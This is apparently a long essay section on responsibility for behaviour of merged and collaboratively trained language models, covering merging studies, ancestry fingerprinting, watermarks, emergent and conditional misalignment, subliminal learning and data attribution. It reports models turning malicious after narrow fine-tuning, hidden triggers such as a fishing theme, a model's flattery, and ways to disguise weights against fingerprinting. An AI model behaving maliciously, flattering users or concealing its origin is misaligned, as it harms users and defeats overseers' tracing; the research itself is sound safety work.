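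*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which randomly sets a share $p$ of the changes to zero before merging and divides the rest by $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.9, a change of 0.001 has a 90% chance of becoming zero and a 10% chance of becoming 0.01, so the average stays the same. Yu and colleagues could often drop 90% or even 99% of the changes with little effect on performance. The method failed on models that had undergone much more further training, whose weights had changed by up to about 0.03 instead of the usual 0.002.

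One group merged models on ordinary processors, without graphics cards, and one of the merged models ranked first among models with 7 billion weights on a public leaderboard. Almost anyone with a decent computer can therefore release a capable model.

### What merging does to safety

Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in a paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", found that merging one misaligned model with well-behaved ones can make the result unsafe. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, cite that work but ask what happens when both models have had safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of a Google model with 1 billion weights to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two in equal shares.

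| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

A fourth method, SLERP, which moves from one model to the other along an arc, gave almost the same results as plain averaging. Refusal survived every merge, but grading did not. Random guessing among four grades would be right a quarter of the time, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade. Someone who tested only for refusals would have concluded that merging had kept the models safe.

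Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference in size between the two models' weight changes. The refusing model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. Where the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusing model's change prevailed 73.5% of the time. The two sets of changes were not simply cancelling each other out, because their overall directions were almost unrelated.

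The size of the changes does not seem to be the whole explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on as few examples as the grading model, large changes became much rarer, yet grading accuracy was still only 10.5% with plain averaging and 0.4% with TIES. DARE with TIES shifted the balance to 20.0% for grading and 29.2% for refusals, but the model was then bad at both. They have not yet tried rescaling the original changes to equal size, which would be a cleaner test. All these results come from one small model and one pair of skills.

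Their study also suggests that inspecting the weights is a poor substitute for testing. They identified the attention heads (the parts of a network that draw information from earlier words) that the grading model needed. The merged models still relied on 49–65% of those heads but could no longer grade.

People also merge a fine-tuned model back towards its own base, for instance to make its confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that this lowered two models' safety scores on a test of toxic language to about the level of the base models, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. It argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base, which anyone can already download. This argument is reasonable for a merge with a model's own base, but it does not help a user much if they expected the safety of the fine-tuned version.

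Merging can also restore safety training that fine-tuning has weakened, which can happen even when all the new examples are harmless. *SafeMERGE* merges safety-trained layers into a fine-tuned model only where the model's own layers have drifted away from safe behaviour. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues report in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that adding the changes from safety training to a specialist model made it safer without making it less useful.

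*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that a merge can be unsafe even when every model in it has passed its safety tests. The publisher of a fine-tuned model cannot rule this out in advance, because a hundred models with the same base can form 4,950 pairs, and each pair can be merged in any proportions and by any method. Whoever makes the merge has only one result to test and can decide not to publish it. By the control test, they are usually better able to prevent harm than the people whose models they used.

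### Parents that nobody wrote down

A model's page on Hugging Face has an optional field for naming the base model, and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Horwitz and colleagues mapped the site's models and found that more than 60% had no documented parent. The site had 2.9 million repositories by July 2026, and Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

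These records help people fix problems as well as assign blame. If somebody discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, warning the people who use its descendants requires knowing which models those are. Many users never deal with the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other people's models, had 16.4% of downloads among models less than a year old in August 2025, more than any other publisher. It also found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

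*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Publishers did so mainly to record where a model came from and to reproduce it, while users mostly worried about quality and reliability.

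Knowing the base model was critical to 48.8% of publishers when choosing a model, compared with 25.0% of users. The two groups also disagreed about where important information should go, so a user may miss a fact that the publisher recorded. Publishers blamed gaps in the documentation on lack of time and technical complexity. About 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part. If participants care more about documentation than those who didn't respond, the true figures for tracing are even lower.

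### Reading a recipe from the weights

Missing records matter less if a model's origin can be identified from its weights. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Unrelated models typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim. The published analysis then disappeared, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

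Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA so that anyone can run such a comparison. It fingerprints a model by reading small samples of its weights over the internet. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes around two minutes and downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. From each large table of weights, the tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. The positions of the blocks depend on the table's role, layer and size but not on its contents, so the tool reads matching positions in any two models of the same shape.

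It then compares the fingerprint with those of 37 well-known base models. The comparison covers the variation within each layer, the sampled weights themselves, and some small vectors that the network uses to rescale its internal values. It also covers singular values, which describe how strongly each table of weights stretches its input in different directions. Reordering the neurons does not change the singular values.

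The same samples can show what went into a merge. If a merge is a weighted sum of its parents, then a sample of the merge is the same weighted sum of their samples. Suppose an investigator suspects that a model is a merge of A and B, and has samples from three positions:

| Position | Base | Model A | Model B | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 1.000 | 1.012 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.030 | 2.009 |
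| 3 | 3.000 | 2.990 | 2.990 | 2.991 |

At position 1, only A differs from the base. The suspect's weight moved by 0.012 and A's by 0.020, so A's share is 0.012/0.020 = 0.6. Position 2 gives B a share of 0.009/0.030 = 0.3. Position 3 checks both shares. A and B each lowered that weight by 0.010, so the merge should have lowered it by 0.006 + 0.003 = 0.009, and it did. The shares must add up to one, so the base's share is 0.1.

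Real samples contain hundreds of thousands of numbers and never fit perfectly, so modelDNA finds the shares that make the squared errors as small as possible:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Here $y$ is the suspect's sample, $x_0$ is the base's sample, and $x_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the sample and share of candidate $i$. Subtracting the base is essential because models with the same base are so alike that a calculation on their raw weights can hardly distinguish them, whereas the changes from separate fine-tunings usually point in nearly unrelated directions. Requiring the shares to add up to one makes the subtraction possible.

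### How well it works, and when it abstains

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 real models whose parents the publishers had documented. They set aside two in advance as cases the tool could not handle fully. For all 13 of the others, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates, and it made no false claims of descent in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. On the tool's probability scale, the true parents scored at least 0.94 and the wrong parents at most 0.66. The test is too small to show that errors are very rare, because a tool that was wrong in 2.8% of comparisons would still make no mistakes in 107 about one time in twenty.

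For merged models, modelDNA's estimates of each parent's share were compared with recipes published by the models' makers. Monarch-7B has three parents with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values. In NeuralPipe-7B, the shares vary from layer to layer, and the estimates followed the published pattern closely.

Yet modelDNA labelled the Monarch result "ambiguous". Adding a second parent always improves the fit a little by chance, so the tool reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. The mixture removed 78% for NeuralPipe but only 21.9% for Monarch, partly because DARE had added random noise. An ordinary fine-tuned model that is only a sibling of one of the candidates can reach about 25%, so a threshold low enough to catch Monarch would also have mislabelled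 some of these models as merges.

The tool is cautious because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent. It reports a match only when the probability is at least 0.90, and calls the evidence suggestive between 0.50 and 0.90. If it cannot compute one of its signals, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing data never count as proof of descent. Its reports describe weights as "statistically consistent" with a particular origin and show how unrelated models score. A false entry in the parentage field can be grounds for suspicion, but leaving the field empty never is.

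I expect a fair tribunal would want the same priorities, but they make the tool less useful for clearing someone. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the two models that Bin Adil and Aamir had set aside, has 48 layers because its makers expanded a 32-layer model. The tool reported no match and a difference in the number of layers, so a "no match" result does not mean that a model is original.

The result also depends on which candidate ancestors the investigator lists. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. When the list included Monarch, modelDNA assigned it the whole share of the ancestry. When the list included only more distant ancestors, modelDNA assigned one of them a share of 0.44, although it again did not classify the model as a merge. An investigator who overlooked the true parent could mistake such a share for part of a merge recipe.

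### Which model came first

Fingerprints can show that two models are related without showing which came first. This matters if both contain the same backdoor, because the maker of the later model may have inherited it unknowingly. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) determine which model came first by using a third model from the same family, called the witness.

In a two-weight example, a parent model is at (0, 0), one child is at (1, 0), and another child, the witness, is at (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the witness are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is the parent. For real models, the method does the same calculation with one dimension per weight.

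It gives the right answer if

$$\rho < \frac{s}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the changes that led to the child and to the witness, and $s$ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. If the child changed a tenth as much as the witness, $\rho$ must be below 0.05. In practice $\rho$ is usually tiny, because people fine-tune models for different purposes. The method is most likely to fail when the child has barely changed or when the witness has had very similar training.

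Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, it correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child decisions, compared with 74–77% for two earlier methods. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. They took the correct answers from Hugging Face's pages, so mistakes in those records may explain some of the apparent errors and successes.

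Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The method also needs a set of models already known to be related. When Li and colleagues merged two models from one family, the method placed the merged model below their common ancestor about 96–97% of the time with one witness, but it cannot identify which two models were merged. They make no claims about merges across families or about models altered to mislead an investigator.

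### Marks and signatures

Contributors could also mark their own work. In *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026), each person in a chain of fine-tunings adds a watermark to the weights before passing the model on. The contributor's secret key selects groups of weights and assigns each weight a plus or minus sign. Each group encodes one bit, which is 1 if the sum of its weights, multiplied by their assigned signs, is positive and 0 if it is negative.

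Suppose a group has weights 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, with signs +, − and −. The sum is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1, which stands for 0. To write a 1 with a safety margin of 0.5, the contributor has to raise the sum by 0.6. Moving each weight by 0.2 in the direction of its sign gives 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and the new sum is 0.5. Real groups are much larger, so each weight moves far less. Later fine-tuning shifts individual weights, but the sum tends to keep its sign.

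In chains with three rounds of fine-tuning and four contributors, every 32-bit mark remained fully readable. In another test, one model held twelve contributors' marks. Zhang and colleagues accept a claim if at least 24 of the 32 bits match. They tried 50 invalid keys against each of four contributors' marks and wrongly accepted one of the 200 claims. With an older method, they accepted 176. A random guess would pass about 0.35% of the time, so an investigator who tried the keys of 1,000 people could expect three or four false matches. Requiring 29 matching bits would cut the chance of a random match to about one in 780,000, and the marks would still have passed after the harshest compression they tried, which stores each weight in four bits. This stricter threshold would have rejected one of the four marks after they deleted 60% of the weights at random.

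Contributors would also have to register their marks before release. Applying any key to any model produces some 32-bit string, so without registration, someone could falsely claim that the string was a mark they had planted long ago.

Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, and did not test merging. Halving a contributor's changes in a merge might push some sums across zero. The larger problem is that watermarks depend on cooperation. They help people who want credit, but a contributor who plants a backdoor can leave out the mark or withhold the key. Even a readable mark can't be used to find out what else its owner changed.

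A signed manifest is simpler. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the list, so users can check that their files are exactly the ones released. A bill of materials also lists what went into the model, such as its parent models, data and software. Standards for AI bills of materials exist, including one in the software format SPDX 3.0. Ajibode and colleagues report that few people have adopted these standards, and that the bills are hard to produce because the necessary information is often missing.

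Manifests would suit merges particularly well. If the publisher listed the hashes of the parent models, the software version, each parent's share and any random seed that DARE used, others could download the same files, repeat the merge on an ordinary processor and compare the results. This would confirm how the publisher made the merge, but not how the parents acquired their behaviour. The manifest's signature also identifies only the holder of a key, who may be anonymous.

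### Relatives that leave no trace

These methods for comparing weights miss distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. The new model can reproduce the original's behaviour without sharing any of its weights. Comparing outputs may reveal some of these connections, and it also works for models that run only on a company's servers. Li and colleagues tested Nikolic and colleagues' output-comparison method on their collection of models. It identified 146 of 160 descendants and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. But those descendants had inherited weights, so the result does not show how well the method would detect distillation.

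Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also disguise the weights. Rearranging or rotating them without changing the model's answers defeats most of modelDNA's comparisons, although singular values can still reveal the origin. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that researchers have defeated fingerprints that once seemed robust. They also acknowledge that they cannot detect an opponent who can retrain the model extensively. Ancestry tests are therefore more reliable when records were kept carelessly than when someone has deliberately hidden a model's origin.

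Even a complete and accurate record of a merged model's ancestry would not show which parent caused a behaviour. In Choudhary and colleagues' plain average, each parent contributed exactly half, yet the merged model kept most of one parent's skill and lost most of the other's. An investigator who divided the blame by those shares would hold the grading model's maker half responsible for the merged model's refusal of almost one in five harmless requests, even though the grading model itself answered all of them.

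## Behaviour that no contributor intended

When a merged model is unsafe even though all its parents passed their tests, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Training can also make a model unsafe without anyone being at fault, because language models sometimes learn far more from examples than the suppliers meant to teach, and harmless-looking data can undo safety training.

### Bad car advice and bank robbery

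In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

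Bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer them correctly, subtly wrongly or obviously wrongly. Training on correct answers did not make models misaligned, but training on wrong answers in any subject made them broadly misaligned. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. This is a problem for volunteer projects because reviewers are more likely to miss a subtle error, and the contributor may sincerely believe it.

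Training examples do not have to be wrong to cause misalignment. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, was enough. Nobody who contributed that opinion could reasonably have expected it to make a chatbot malicious.

In Wang and colleagues' explanation, the model learns internal patterns that represent the many villains and sarcastic characters in its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these patterns because the advice fits such characters, and the model takes on their other habits too. When Wang and colleagues strengthened one "toxic persona" pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned without any fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding such a structure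 before fine-tuning, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces similar patterns to documents in the original training text. If this explanation is right, whoever trained the base model partly caused the misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the average fine-tuning question in the base model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the same content in a different format, for instance as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona.

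These results matter for the knowledge test because they suggest that someone could have foreseen part of the damage. But predicting it requires the base model, the whole set of fine-tuning questions and some idea of what users will ask. A coordinator usually has all three, while a contributor who sent in fifty answers does not.

Some researchers doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the data, such as answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues in response that length explains why some repaired models seemed immune to a second round of bad training, not why models become misaligned in the first place. Domingues and colleagues add that the measured rate changes with the test questions, the judge and the threshold, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in very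 different ways. The basic effect is still easy to reproduce. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

### When good data hide the bad

In a shared project, bad examples are usually mixed with many good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the total number of examples at 6,000 and varied the share with wrong answers. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, so mixing in good examples seems to help prevent it.

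Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations partly hides the misalignment the code causes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on such mixtures. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, 25.0% were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

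A model trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The fishing theme works as a trigger, much like the "natural" trojans that the TrojAI programme found, and an investigator could easily accuse whoever contributed the fish recipes of planting it.

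### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

Contributors often use a language model to write their examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on such text can acquire traits of the model that wrote it, even when the text is unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights. They told the model that it loved wolves, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, and no reviewer reading the remaining lists could have noticed anything wrong. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists, without telling it anything about wolves. The share of its answers about favourite animals that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before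 this training to 50.4% afterwards.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. Telling the first model to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. The second model learns to imitate those numbers, most easily by shifting its own activations in much the same direction. That shift also affects its answers about animals. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the effect.

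The direction depends on the model. Blank and colleagues found that a direction taken from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, which fits the observation that traits pass mainly between copies of the same base model. People who swap adapters or fine-tune a shared model normally use the same base. A coordinator could reduce the risk of transfer by asking contributors to generate text with an unrelated model. The same precaution may help with AI raters. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that traits can pass through an AI judge's scores, but they detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

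Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. When they tested the wolf model without the opening instruction used in training, only 12.9% of answers mentioned wolves. Blank and colleagues found that it failed with plain gradient descent and worked only with the more common methods that adjust the step size for each weight. It also varied by trait in a summarising task described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), where a liking for whales passed on almost perfectly but a liking for giraffes did not pass on at all. So whether an innocent contributor's data change the model depends partly on training choices that only the coordinator makes.

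### Ordinary instructions that weaken safety training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two popular sets of ordinary instructions, made well-behaved models less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety after training on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews one explanation, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which would make that training easy to overwrite.

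*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) describes a way to find the few examples that cause most of the damage. After fine-tuning on 100 examples selected this way, more than 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random ones. In a test with GPT-3.5, the selected examples did more harm than an openly harmful set of the same size. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions.

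Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied the idea to a collection of 939,343 examples. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe answers and removed the 20% that matched best. Models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak, and the success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22%. The method worked better than asking a language model to pick out unsafe examples, presumably because the removed examples, which included arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing, did not look unsafe.

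Most of the evidence from federated learning concerns attackers. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), malicious contributors trained on harmful data, and the server could hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones. But honest contributors fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions, so averaging their updates could well weaken its safety too, in which case there would be no malicious contributor for the server to find.

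### Dividing the cause

Let $v(S)$ be the amount of bad behaviour in a model trained on the contributions of a group $S$, and let $N$ be the group of all contributors. The leave-one-out value of contributor $i$ is the difference it makes to remove their contribution and train again:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total instead. Imagine the $n$ contributors joining one at a time, and record how much the bad behaviour increases when $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of that increase over every possible order:

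$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

Here $P_i$ is the group that joined before $i$. These orders determine who is in the group, not when training uses their data.

Suppose the contributions of A and B are harmful only together, and the harm is either 0 or 1. Removing either contribution prevents the harm, so both leave-one-out values are 1. The harm appears when the second contributor joins, whichever one that is, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of ½. GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI attributed to several changes that each looked beneficial, may have been a case like this.

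If instead either contribution is enough to cause the harm by itself, removing one changes nothing because the other still causes it, so both leave-one-out values are 0. The harm now occurs as soon as the first contribution is added, and each Shapley value is again ½.

| Case | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only together | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Each sufficient alone | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

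Leave-one-out values add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so they are not shares of the effect. They are relevant to the control test, because a contributor with a value of 1 could have prevented the harm by staying out. Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, but here they are the same whether each contributor could have prevented the harm or neither could. An investigator who relied on leave-one-out values alone would clear both contributors in the second case, even if each had deliberately sent enough poison to ruin the model.

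Shares also depend on whom the investigator counts. Suppose either A's or B's data is enough to produce the behaviour, but only if the coordinator accepts it. If the investigator counts only A and B, their Shapley values are ½ each. If the coordinator is included, it gets ⅔, and A and B get ⅙ each. In a permissionless run, a guilty contributor could also shift part of the blame by registering twice. If A splits the harmful data between two identities, neither of which is sufficient alone, and the coordinator is left out, the two identities together get ⅓ and B's share rises from ½ to ⅔.

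Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for large projects because it requires training a separate model for every possible group of contributors. With 20 contributors, that means 1,048,576 models, whereas leave-one-out needs only 21. Some of the methods that *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews retrain on randomly selected subsets instead.

### Estimating influence without retraining

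Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out value from a single trained model. If $\phi(\theta)$ now measures the behaviour of a model with weights $\theta$, the estimate for example $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$ and $\nabla\phi$ is the gradient of the behaviour. $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Roughly, the formula works out how far the example pushed the weights and how much that push changed the behaviour.

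If a model's only weight is fitted to the average of 1, 2 and 6, that weight is 3. Without the 6 it would be 1.5, so the true leave-one-out effect of the 6 is 1.5. The formula gives 1. The error shrinks as data are added, and with 1,000 numbers it is 0.1%.

The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that people rarely train these models that far. It also notes that influence functions tend to miss the effects of groups, which is a serious weakness when several contributors cause a behaviour together. Calculating $H$ exactly is impractical too, so researchers approximate it or leave it out, as Reddy and colleagues did. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the real effects of changing a language model's data.

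The best check is to remove the examples with the highest scores and train again. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, training 12 models for each condition.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | About 45% |
| A random 20% removed | Almost unchanged |
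| The most influential 20% removed | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% removed | Almost 55% |

So the scores contain real information about large groups of examples. The experiment also shows that the causes can be very redundant, since training on a random 5% of the advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. If 20 people had each supplied a random twentieth, removing any one person's share would have made almost no difference, even though one share alone could have been enough to cause the misalignment. Each person's leave-one-out value would be close to zero, and each person's Shapley value would be about a twentieth of the total.

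Scores for single examples are weaker evidence. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could trace a model's malicious answers to the insecure code that caused them. Given one insecure and one secure example, their method scored the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where guessing would achieve 50%. A coordinator could use scores like these to decide which data to inspect first, but they are a poor basis for accusing a contributor.

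Attribution scores also vary between models. Paulo and colleagues found that scores calculated with one model helped to filter data for another, but worked less well than scores calculated with the second model itself. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An investigator should therefore choose the method before seeing the scores, and a coordinator who may share the blame should not choose it.

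### Training order and chance

The same contributions can produce different models depending on the order in which they are used. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. If the secure code had come first, the model would probably have ended up misaligned. The person who supplied the insecure code can therefore seem harmless or harmful depending on the coordinator's schedule. The repair may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations and could still provoke misaligned answers with prompts that resembled code.

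Training also involves chance, for example in an adapter's starting weights or the order of the batches. To measure the leave-one-out effects of 50 examples on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) averaged over 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Suppose the misalignment rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and one contributor's data raise the rate by 0.5 points. An investigator would need about 128 runs with those data and 128 without them for the difference to be twice its standard error.

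Averaging over many training runs shows what a contribution usually does, but a person harmed by a model wants to know what the contribution did in the run that produced that model. If the coordinator kept the random seeds, the order of the data and software that gives exactly repeatable results, an investigator can repeat that run without the contribution. The result may be a fluke of that seed, so both tests are worth doing.

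### When attribution can support a finding of fault

Attribution is most useful when an investigator has the original contributions and the resources to retrain the model. Retraining without a contribution shows whether the harm depended on it, and training on that contribution alone shows whether it was sufficient to cause the harm. The second test can reveal poisoned contributions that the first misses because the others still cause the harm when any one is removed. A large effect in either test that recurs across several random seeds is good evidence that the contribution was a cause.

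A leave-one-out value is not by itself evidence of fault, because the calculation ignores what anyone knew. A poisonous fish recipe and an arithmetic story could get the same score, even though the contributor who wrote the recipe had an obvious reason to expect harm and the one who wrote the story had none. When contributions are harmful only together, every contributor can have a leave-one-out value of 1 without having known what the others would send. The coordinator is often the only one who could have seen the combination and tested it.

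If the effect comes from thousands of small contributions, attribution can only give a noisy estimate of each contributor's share. These estimates may help a coordinator decide which data to remove or how to divide the cost of a repair, but a share of one-twentieth does not show that the contributor did anything wrong. In a federated project with secure aggregation, an investigator may be unable to estimate shares at all, because the test would need to remove an individual update that only its contributor ever had.

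## Who can fairly be held responsible

Even when nobody can trace a behaviour to its source, the people it harmed can reasonably ask someone to explain what happened and pay for the damage. Political theorists and philosophers have long studied a similar problem in governments and companies, where many people contribute to a result none chose.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and whether they acted willingly.

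Individuals can fairly be held responsible more often than people expect if the question is narrow enough. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, gives the example of an oil spill. Someone may well have caused the failure to take the usual safety precautions, even if no individual caused all the environmental damage. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because competent officials should expect common kinds of mistake even if they cannot predict who will make them. Thompson accepts that the blame assigned to individuals may still add up to much less than the harm.

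In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, explain that the other three arise when developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", when people blame the computer, and when companies own software but refuse liability for it. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more believable, because every statistical model makes some errors and a careless developer can pass off errors caused by negligence as unavoidable.

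### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can create a gap in which no one can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they control it. Suppose a lift that learns from traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did nothing wrong. According to Matthias, it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

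A footnote concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Someone also chooses to publish a model, even if nobody chose its behaviour.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that there is no responsibility gap, because people choose what a model optimises, what data it learns from and where it is used. Someone who makes a fair die chooses to give it six sides, even though they don't choose which number comes up. Similarly, developers choose the process that determines how likely each answer is, and they can be liable if that process made a certain kind of harm foreseeable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

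Hilbert's argument is convincing for a company that trains its own model. It is less helpful for an open training run, where it shows that people made deliberate choices but does not settle how to divide responsibility among them. Hilbert lists this among the questions existing law does not yet answer well.

### When a group is itself an agent

Another possibility is to hold the group responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) builds on work with the philosopher Philip Pettit and sets three conditions for this. The group must be able to make moral judgments and act on them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control its own choices. A company with suitable procedures can meet all three conditions, unlike pedestrians caught in a stampede.

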